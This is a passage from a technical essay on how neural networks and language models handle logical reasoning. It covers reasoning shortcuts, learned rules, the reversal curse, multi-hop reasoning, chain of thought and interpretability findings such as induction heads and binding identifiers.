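Van Krieken and colleagues say the most reliable remedy is to label some of the symbols directly, although this is expensive and gives up part of the appeal of learning from sums. A second task that uses the same symbols can also help. In the exclusive-or example, the second task could be to predict whether both digits are 1. A network that swaps the digits would get this wrong for two 1s, because it would read them as two 0s.

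Other remedies change the network or its training. Reading each digit separately removes many shortcuts, as the three-digit case shows. A network that reads all three digits together can assign each input any of the four combinations with the right label, which allows 4⁴ × 4⁴, or 65,536, mappings. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) adds a second network that must reconstruct the original digits from the symbols. Different inputs then need different symbols, which leaves 4! × 4!, or 576, mappings. Only one of these is correct, and the trained network still learned a shortcut.

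*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses prototypes, which are typical examples of each symbol. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) put rules and constraints into a single matrix. They found that the way a system couples its logic to the network strongly affects how well it avoids shortcuts.

When the data can't determine the right reading, a network could at least represent the uncertainty, but most systems can't because they treat the digits as independent. If two images show different digits, one 0 and one 1, such a network can represent uncertainty about which is which only by giving each image a 50% chance of being a 0. The four possible pairs would then each have probability 0.25, and the exclusive-or would be 1 with probability only 0.5, so the network would no longer predict the label.

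van Krieken and colleagues also trained a network with a separate output for each pair of digits. With a suitable training objective, it learned to give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each when the digits differed, so it predicted the label with confidence but left the digits open. Another approach is to train several networks and compare them, since their disagreements show which symbols are ambiguous.

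Marconato and colleagues conclude that a new architecture alone cannot prevent shortcuts, and they consider preventing them without costly labels an open problem.

### Learning the rules as well

All these systems need someone to supply the rules. In 2018 Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette published ∂ILP, which learns rules by backpropagation. A designer provides templates for the rules. The system generates the candidate rules that fit the templates, gives each an adjustable weight, and applies them for a fixed number of steps, weighting each conclusion by the weight of its rule.

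For example, suppose Ann is Bob's parent, Bob is Cal's parent, and the system has to learn what a grandparent is. One candidate rule is "x is a grandparent of z if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z". Another has the same conditions but concludes that z is a grandparent of x. If both start with a weight of 0.5, the system gives a degree of 0.5 both to "Ann is Cal's grandparent" and to "Cal is Ann's grandparent". The first is labeled true in the training examples and the second false, so backpropagation raises the weight of the first rule and lowers that of the second. Both rules have variables and a direction, and training on examples selects between them.

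However, while the weights are between 0 and 1, the system applies a blend of rules, and choosing the rule with the largest weight afterwards can change its answers. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) avoids this with different arithmetic. Its choice operator selects one formula from a list. Suppose formula A has a weight of 0.7 and a degree of truth of 0.6, while formula B has a weight of 0.3 and a degree of truth of 0.2. Only A's weight is above 0.5, so the extracted rule is A, which is true after rounding.

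| Arithmetic | Calculation | Result | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1 − (1 − 0.7 × 0.6)(1 − 0.3 × 0.2) | 0.45 | false |
| Minimum and maximum | the larger of min(0.7, 0.6) and min(0.3, 0.2) | 0.6 | true |

With multiplication, the trained system and the extracted rule disagree. With minimum and maximum they always agree, so extraction loses no accuracy.

Bizzaro and Daniele tested their system on 12 sets of tabular data using the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The system averaged 0.85, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary neural network. A rival system that uses multiplication averaged 0.87, but the rules extracted from it scored 0.84. The new system fell furthest behind the neural network on tasks with many categories, such as recognising the 26 letters, where it scored 0.77 against 0.93.

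They also tested it on noughts and crosses with handwritten digits in place of the marks. The only label was whether X had won, so the system had to learn to read the images and find the rule at the same time. In 4 of 30 runs it found the exact formula, which lists the eight winning lines. They named the symbols only after training, by checking which digit each unit responded to. This avoids assuming that the symbols have their intended meanings, but it requires someone who can recognise the digits.

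In a third test, on predicting wildfire risk, the system outperformed a modified version of ∂ILP whenever there were rules to learn, and its lead was larger when there were more candidates. But its formulas have no variables, and Bizzaro and Daniele leave the extension to first-order logic for later work.

Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, evolve the rules instead of learning them by backpropagation. Their systems start with no rules and random weights. In each generation, copies of the parent system receive one extra rule or none, and either keep the old weights or start with new random ones. The copies then train their networks, and one of the best performers becomes the next parent. Later rules override earlier ones, so a system can learn a default first and its exceptions afterwards, for example that birds fly and then that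 penguins don't.

In 150 runs with 30 hidden sets of rules, the median system answered nearly 100% of cases correctly. It needed far more computation than an ordinary neural network with similar accuracy. The experiments did not test chaining, because every rule led directly to the final answer and none could use another's conclusion as a premise.

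## From 2017: language models, learned associations and tests of logic

The systems that learned their own rules still used a rule language that a designer had chosen, but language models start without one. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and developers soon trained transformers on a large share of the text on the internet. Much of that text contains arguments, but no one marks which steps are valid. If these models can reason, their ability came from learning which words tend to follow others.

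### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a piece of text and gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Its training error at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.61. If it gave 0.9, the error would be about 0.11. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce this error.

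The simplest model with the same aim is the bigram model, which estimates the probability of each word from how often it has followed the word before it. After "is", it makes the same prediction whether the sentence is about France or Peru. It also has little evidence about pairs that never occurred in its training text. *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* explains that bigram models usually estimate the probability of these pairs from how common the second word is, and describes the alternative of learning from similar words.

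Counting word sequences doesn't work for long contexts, because most of them are new. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs and about 1.6 × 10²⁸ sequences of six words. A neural network can handle a new context because it represents words and phrases as vectors, and it treats the new context much like familiar ones with similar vectors.

Networks still seem to begin by learning how often things occur together. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) trained models on speech to children, together with markers for things in the child's surroundings, and measured how much each marker helped to predict the matching word. Early in training, this benefit depended on how often the marker and the word had occurred together. Later improvements no longer followed those frequencies.

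### Attention as recall

A transformer combines information from different words through attention. Each position in the text has three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The network scores each key against a position's query by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and attention's output at that position is the average of the values with those weights.

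Suppose two words have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query is (0.8, 0.2). The scores are 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying them by a sharpness β of 5 gives 4 and 1, and raising e to these powers gives 54.6 and 2.7. The first key's share of the total is 0.95 and the second's is 0.05. If the values are the same as the keys, the output is (0.95, 0.05), which is much closer to the first key than the query was.

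This looks like the pattern completion of Hopfield's network, and Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, proved that the two match. They gave the network a new energy, in which x₁, x₂ and so on are the stored patterns, ξ is the current state, and a dot stands for the same multiplying and adding that gives the scores:

E = −(1/β) ln(e^(βx₁·ξ) + e^(βx₂·ξ) + …) + ½ ξ·ξ + a constant

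The first term falls when the state closely matches a stored pattern, and the second keeps the state from growing without limit. The proof has three steps:

1. The first term curves downwards, so a flat surface that touches it at the current state lies on or above it everywhere else. The slope of that surface is minus the weighted average of the stored patterns, with the same weights that attention uses.
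2. Replacing the first term with this surface turns the energy into a bowl whose lowest point is the weighted average. Moving there cannot raise the true energy. In the example, the energy without its constant falls from −0.47 to −0.50.
3. A transformer multiplies its vectors by learned matrices to get queries, keys and values. With these in place of ξ and the patterns, and β set to 1/√d, where d is the length of a key, the update becomes the transformer's formula for attention.

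Without the learned matrices, the Hopfield update matches only a simple attention layer. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) specifies that this layer has a single head (one set of queries, keys and values) and matrices that leave the vectors unchanged. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes attention as a limiting case of a more general family of Hopfield networks.

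The new network can also store far more patterns than Hopfield's, whose limit was about 0.15 patterns per unit. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the number of random patterns the new network can hold grows exponentially with the length of the vectors. The network usually retrieves a well-separated pattern in one update. If several patterns are similar, it returns their average.

Attention differs from Hopfield's network in two ways that matter for logic. Its patterns come from the model's input text, so it can link things that appear together only once. And because queries and keys come from different matrices, a word for rain can attend strongly to a word for a wet street without the reverse being true. But the weights never reach exactly 0 or 1, so attention on its own is still recall by similarity. Researchers later found attention heads that help track who fills which role.

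### Facts that run one way

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one order can use it in the other. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". They used 30 facts for each order and wrote each fact in 30 different ways.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
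|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

A model trained on sentences that put a name before its description gave the right name no higher probability than a random name when prompted with the description. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data did not help.

The transformer fails in the opposite way to Hopfield's network. The transformer's learned links run one way, so it misses the step from "A is B" to "B is A", which is valid for statements of identity. The two-way weights in Hopfield's network would allow that step, but they would also allow the invalid step from a wet street to rain.

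They also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Cruise as her son. GPT-4 may have been trained to withhold information about private people, but Llama models without such training showed the same kind of gap. Models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the difficulty is with facts stored in the weights.

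By 2026 the gap had become much smaller. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the original order and 74% when the question reversed that order. Letting the model write out its thinking first cut the difference from about 9 percentage points to 2.

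Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple choice, and Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have two-way associations but cannot always recall them. This doesn't quite follow, because if the right name is among the options, a model can use the forward link from each name to find the one that leads to the description. Written thinking could help in the same way, by producing names to check.

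Sometimes hiding the first item of a fact during training, and having the model fill it in, can also reduce the problem. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this on facts about invented celebrities in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to 45.0% for a model that otherwise predicts the next word, and reached 86.4% for a model that reads in both directions. If training never hid the first item, accuracy was 0%. The networks' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier found no consistent step from one to the other. The models therefore seem to have learned a second association instead of deriving the reverse from the first, although the test could have missed a more complicated connection.

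*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) found that the reversal curse isn't inherent in transformers. With suitable constraints on their weights, transformers trained on an artificial set of relations developed a representation that supports both reversing a relation and combining it with another.

### Co-occurrence without a usable fact

The wording of the training text can matter even more than its order. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented 20 countries, each with a capital famous for some animal. One set of texts stated these facts plainly in ten wordings, and the other referred to them indirectly. For instance, an indirect passage might give three cities different colours and then state the colour of Andoria's capital without naming it. All three cities appear equally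 often with Andoria, so co-occurrence does not identify the capital.

They trained Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on each set. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Plain statements | Indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversed question | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Comparison that uses the fact | 65.0 | 84.0 |
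| Two facts combined | 38.8 | 92.5 |

With plain statements, the model was about as likely to name the capital after "is not" as after "is", just as associations in people ignore negation. With indirect references, the "not" made a clear difference.

The learning method was the same in both cases. With plain statements, the network could reduce its error by linking words that occur together, and it learned only those links. That was not enough to reduce its error on the indirect texts, from which it learned something it could use as a premise. The problem with plain statements also occurred in larger models, as a version with 70 billion weights trained on them scored only 35.0% on combining two facts.

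### Two facts, no written steps

Questions that require combining facts test chaining, but a correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined them. For example, Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Summer Olympics. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics the year she was born could answer from a direct association between her and the United States. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

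Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out such associations by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 sets of facts. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the sets, the training also included two-step questions, such as where Russ's spouse was born. For the other 243, the models answered questions about single facts well. They could also combine the facts if they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

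One possible cause is the order in which the layers store the facts. A transformer has to find Hay before it can look up Hay's birthplace, so it needs the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and the model would do much better than chance. Balesni and colleagues forced the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still failed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in other experiments, models often found the middle term but the higher layers did not use it.

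The models succeeded when both facts were in one training document or in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with a real one, for example to say who created an invented person's favourite programming language. So they could chain two separate facts, but not reliably, even when they knew both.

Later models are better at answering multi-step questions without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, while Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it solved some problems from a set on which Sol did badly throughout.

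Open models are still far from being able to chain facts to any depth. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested them in October 2026 with written reasoning switched off. The three models they report in detail combined two facts from the prompt correctly 100% of the time, even among 16 irrelevant chains. When the models had to draw the two facts from their weights, they succeeded 37–64% of the time. With four or more facts, they succeeded at most 12% of the time, although each model had learned every fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that only its largest models, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50% on two-step questions about birth years. Most of its other models scored close to chance.

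The result from the prompt is a clear improvement on what Guo, Zhu and colleagues found in 2025. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* reported that irrelevant premises reduced language models to guessing on arguments like the one concluding that Socrates is mortal. The researchers also trained a small transformer on the task. Its accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then suddenly rose to 100%, so the structure of a transformer was not the obstacle.

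Models still fail more often on longer chains from the prompt. Kimi, one of the models in *ImplicitHop*, was right on 99% of three-step chains, 81% of four-step, 58% of five-step and 29% of six-step. Relative to the previous step, accuracy fell by 18% at the fourth step, 28% at the fifth and 50% at the sixth. If every extra step carried the same risk of error, these drops would be equal. The pattern suggests that the model runs out of layers as well as making occasional errors.

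### Puzzles with statistical giveaways

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied chains of inference in self-contained puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts about Alice, such as that she is smart, and rules such as "if smart and cautious, sad". The task is to decide whether another fact follows. They proved that an n-layer transformer with the BERT design can solve every puzzle that needs up to n − 2 steps. A 12-layer network whose weights they set by hand solved all puzzles of up to ten steps.

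Then they trained the network on examples instead, using puzzles generated in two ways. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The answers-first method decides at random which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce any puzzle, and a network that had learned the logic would do well on both. The columns show the number of steps needed, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

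| Training | Test | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Training on a mixture gave high scores on both kinds of puzzle. But a small change to the answers-first method brought the score on six-step puzzles back down to 55.2%, little better than chance.

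The network had learned to use features that correlate with the answer, such as the number of rules. This correlation comes from logic itself. Because of weakening, extra rules can add conclusions but never remove them, so puzzles with more rules tend to have more true statements. In the rules-first puzzles with more than 40 rules, the answer was "true" well over half the time. The researchers could remove this feature by balancing the data, but they argued that there are countless others and that removing them all at once is impractical.

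BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, so these scores are weak evidence of how a large model would do now. The closest recent comparison is another test by Detkov and colleagues, who put a random network of 50 to 60 points in the prompt as a list of connections. Without writing out steps, the three main models could name a point next to a given one at least 99% of the time, but a point exactly two connections away only 9–40% of the time. The second task is harder than following a single chain, because the model has to consider every branch and exclude points that a shorter route reaches. The result shows that one-pass search through premises is still weak, though not that the models use shortcuts.

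### Believable conclusions

Logical form is also supposed to apply regardless of subject, but people find it difficult to reason this way. From the premises that all students read and that some people who read write essays, many conclude that some students write essays. They are much less willing to conclude that some students are professors from premises of the same form, though both arguments are invalid. In an earlier experiment cited in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

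Lampinen and colleagues gave new problems to people and several language models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. On simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, the content made little difference. On syllogisms like the ones about students, both people and models were more accurate when the right answer agreed with what they already believed.

The third task tests whether people and models respect the direction of a rule. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, one has to turn over the D, as in modus ponens, and the 7, as in modus tollens. In the original experiment, people often chose the 3 instead, which would test the converse. The task is much easier if the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16 and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Most of the models also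 did better with realistic rules.

So associations between contents affect how both people and networks judge an argument's form. Both may still have some grasp of form, since most of the models did respond to whether an argument was valid. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn reasoning mechanisms that are independent of content, but that these are entangled with knowledge of the world.

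The problem persisted in models after 2022. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites results that extend it to various rules of propositional logic. Researchers held a competition on it in 2026, and *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the scoring. A system's score is its accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + c), where c measures the effect of believability. At 90% accuracy, a system with c = 0 scores 90, while one with c = 1 scores about 53. The UFAL-CUNI system avoids the bias by having a language model translate each argument into first-order logic and a separate program decide whether it is valid. It is less clear how strong the effect still is in the best models when they write out their reasoning.

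### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. Every word the model writes becomes input for the next prediction, so the model can use the text as Rumelhart and colleagues' example person uses paper to multiply 343 by 822. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, asked why a chain of thought helps, since it adds no new information about the world.

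Their answer is that experience is local. A page about France gives its capital, and a page about Paris describes its climate, but few pages describe the climate of France's capital. A model can connect the two facts by first writing "Paris".

The same holds for probabilities. Suppose the street is wet on 95% of rainy days and on 29% of all days, and that shoes get wet on 80% of days with a wet street and 10% of days with a dry one. A learner has seen weather with streets and streets with shoes, but never weather with shoes. If it uses the street to link the two, it can estimate the probability of wet shoes on a rainy day as 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.77. A learner that skips the street can do no better than the overall frequency of wet shoes, which is 0.29 × 0.8 + 0.71 × 0.1, or about 0.30.

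Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for variables in a chain, where the learner sees only neighbouring variables together and training pulls all its estimates slightly towards equal probabilities. For neighbours, the learner's estimate is a mixture of the true probability and an equal one. For variables it never saw together, it has no data to counter this pull, so it gives every value the same probability. Estimating through the intermediate variables keeps part of the true relation at each link, so the result is closer to the truth than the direct estimate.

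They then trained transformers on artificial worlds with 100 yes-or-no variables. Each example showed a small group of related variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models estimated the relations in those pairs much better when they wrote out intermediate variables first. They did about as well with intermediates they chose themselves as with an ideal list, but irrelevant intermediates did not help. Writing out steps made no real difference when the examples showed nearly all variables at once. It also did not help models whose examples grouped unrelated variables, because those models had learned no reliable relations to chain together.

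This is good evidence that local associations can support conclusions about things never seen together. But the chain depends on the assumption that the first variable affects the last only through the intermediates. That assumption holds for rain, streets and shoes in the example, but not for penguins, birds and flight.

Written steps also can't use a fact that the model fails to recall. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) argues, in the case of reversed facts, that reasoning can work on the available evidence but does not guarantee access to information stored in the weights.

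### What a fixed number of layers can do

When a transformer answers immediately, its number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on chains of two, three and four facts. The amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the length of the chain, and the number of layers needed grew linearly. They offer a theoretical explanation for the growth in layers.

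In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a more general limit. It applies to transformers whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. A circuit of threshold units can compute anything such a transformer can compute in one pass, using a fixed number of layers and a number of units that grows polynomially with the text's length. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰. The circuits closely resemble McCulloch and Pitts's networks.

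The limit itself needs no unproved assumption, but showing that a particular problem is beyond a transformer usually does. For example, if circuits in TC⁰ could solve the puzzles about Alice for any number of steps, they could solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The assumption that they can't is different from the assumption that P is not equal to NP, and a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not affect it.

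Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a transformer can overcome the limit by writing intermediate steps. If the number of words it can write grows polynomially with the length of the input, it can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The text serves as the tape that McCulloch and Pitts said a network would need to match a Turing machine. Like their designs, the proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

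Practical progress fits the theory. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete without writing out their reasoning. That length has been growing about half as fast as the length of software tasks that models can complete with written reasoning. Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

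### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Whether writing out steps lets models chain inferences reliably became a public argument in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. The paper compared models that write long chains of thought with similar models that don't, on puzzles whose size the researchers could vary. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones.

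One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would get all 1,023 right only about 36% of the time. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply as disks are added, even if the model follows the right procedure and only occasionally makes a mistake.

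*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which its human author credits mostly to the language model Claude Opus, also pointed out that some answers were too long for the models' output limits and that some of the puzzles had no solution. It argued that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, since the Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but little thought about each. These are good reasons not to treat the zero scores as evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning, but they don't show that the models would have succeeded with higher output limits.

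A follow-up by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later in 2025 supported both sides. When the researchers removed the impossible versions of a river-crossing puzzle, models solved very large versions of it. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages.

In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave the model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several independent answers. An ordinary program passed the state of the puzzle from one step to the next, so the solution did not depend on the model's memory of earlier moves.

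## From 2022: circuits for variables inside language models

A model that answers correctly may be applying a rule, or it may have learned a feature that correlates with the right answer, as happened with the puzzles about Alice. Better test questions help distinguish the two, but researchers can also examine the network itself, since they can inspect every weight and activation of an open model. From 2022 they traced circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that together do one job, and found several that keep track of variables.

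### Changing an internal state

At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe it as a shared memory for the layers. Researchers can test what it holds by training a simple classifier to read some fact from it, such as which country the text has paired with Alice. But the classifier may succeed by relying on information that the network never uses.

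Researchers therefore change the vector and watch the output, a method called activation patching. Suppose that, in a text, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. To test whether the activations at "France" determine the answer for Alice, an experimenter runs the model on this text and on a second one with Peru in place of France, then copies the activations at "Peru" into the first run at the position of "France" and changes nothing else. If they do, the output changes to Lima for Alice and stays Bangkok for Bob.

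In an ablation, the experimenter instead sets a component's output to zero. Patching shows that a component can change the answer, while ablation shows whether the model can answer correctly without it. Both require a control, such as a random vector of the same size, because a large enough disturbance anywhere in the network can make the answer wrong. A patch that produces a specific predicted answer, such as "Lima", is better evidence than one that only makes the answer wrong.

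### Induction heads

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes heads that continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "The cat sat on the mat" occurs early in a text and "The cat" occurs again later, these heads raise the probability that the next word is "sat".

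This takes two layers. A head in the earlier layer adds information about the previous word to each position, so the position of "sat" carries information about "cat". When "cat" occurs again, the query of the induction head in the later layer matches that information, and the head copies "sat" into the prediction.

Models depend heavily on such heads when they pick up a pattern from the prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of removing all the induction heads from three models that were predicting made-up sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. The model with 3 billion weights stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

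An induction head still produces an association. It links "cat" to "sat" because "sat" followed "cat" in the text. The link is not a claim about cats, and it does not depend on what the sentences mean. If a text contains "If it rains, the street is wet", an induction head will promote "wet" after a later "the street is", whether or not the text includes a statement that it rained.

However, the procedure that makes these links is general. If we consistently replace every word with another, the head works as before. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of symmetry to define a class of tasks. These include chained lookups, in which the word found in one lookup becomes the query for the next, so a network can get from a to c in a text that contains "a b" and "b c".

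Induction heads appear during training without anyone designing them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, proved that training a simplified transformer moves its weights within a space of only 19 dimensions. In experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head, and the time the head took to emerge grew with the square of the text's length.

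### Binding identifiers

To say where Bob lives, a model has to keep track of which person goes with which country, the same problem as with Audrey and Max. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that models do this by marking the members of each pair with matching vectors, which the researchers call binding identifiers.

On this account, the activations at "France" are the sum of a vector for France and a mark for the first pair, f(France) + b₁. The activations at "Thailand" are f(Thailand) + b₂. The activations at the names include corresponding marks. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose mark matches Bob's.

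Feng and Steinhardt tested this by exchanging the marks in a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights. They averaged the activations for the second country over many texts and subtracted the average for the first, which leaves b₂ − b₁. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should exchange the two marks and nothing else. The table gives the percentage of answers that still agreed with the original text.

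| Change | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Exchange the marks on the countries | 0 | 3 |
| Exchange the marks on the names | 0 | 1 |
| Exchange both | 97 | 99 |
| Random vectors on the countries | 98 | 100 |

Swapping both sets of marks restores the original answers, because each name again matches its own country. This pattern is hard to explain unless the marks work as labels.

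The marks don't simply record a word's position in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that the two names swapped places, the answers hardly changed. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later found that a small part of the activations encodes the order in which things are mentioned. Changing that part makes the model give a different attribute for the same thing.

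Smolensky's tensor products bind by multiplying, whereas a transformer only adds these marks. Addition is enough because the transformer keeps a separate vector for each word, so the sum at "France" shows which mark belongs to France.

The same marks work in other tasks. Feng and Steinhardt took a text with three pairs and replaced its marks with marks from the same task or a different one. Marks from the same task gave 88% accuracy. Those from a task that lists all the names before all the countries gave 87%, those from a task about fruits 80%, and those from one about coloured shapes 71%. Marks from a task whose attributes are several tokens long gave only 47%, still above the 31% for random vectors. Every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tested used binding identifiers, and exchanging the marks worked more reliably in larger models. They also found one question-answering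 task that the model solved in another way.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that models rely on several binding mechanisms. Which one dominates can depend on the training data. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text bound items mainly by their place in a list, while models also trained on images mostly matched the content, even when tested on text.

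### A sequence through three stages

Binding identifiers keep track of which value goes with which name, but a rule also needs variables that stand for anything at all. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for these with a task that psychologists have used on infants. A prompt contains two groups of three random tokens and an unfinished third group:

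- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, …

The groups have the form ABA, so the answer is "ks". In other prompts the form is ABB and the answer would be "ixe". Since the tokens are random, nothing in the training text links them, and an ordinary induction head is no help because nothing has followed "ixe" before. Llama-3.1 70B, with 70 billion weights, gave the right answer 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues traced the answer through three kinds of attention head:

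1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third token of each complete group with the tokens before it. The second "iac" matches the first one. The head then passes on the place of the matching token in its group, not the token itself, so its output is much the same for "iac" and "ptest". In effect, it marks both as A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third place in the earlier groups, find A there both times, and predict that A comes next.
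3. In late layers, retrieval heads use A as a pointer. They attend to the token that fills that role in the unfinished group and copy it, which gives "ks".

To test the account of the early heads, Yang and colleagues compared "iac, ilege, iac" with "ilege, iac, iac". Both end in the token "iac", which plays the role of A in the first and B in the second. Copying a head's output at that token from one run into the other shifted the answer from "ks" towards "ixe", so the output must encode the token's role, either alongside the token itself or instead of it.

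Ablations showed that the model needs all three kinds of head. As Yang and colleagues removed the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed heads with the smallest effects from the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of the model's 5,120 heads to cause the same drop.

A head's influence on the symbolic stage had almost no correlation with how much it behaved like an ordinary induction head (r = 0.11), but correlated strongly (r = 0.86) with a measure of how much it contributes to function vectors, which represent the task a prompt demonstrates. So the symbolic induction heads are largely heads that other researchers had already found by studying function vectors.

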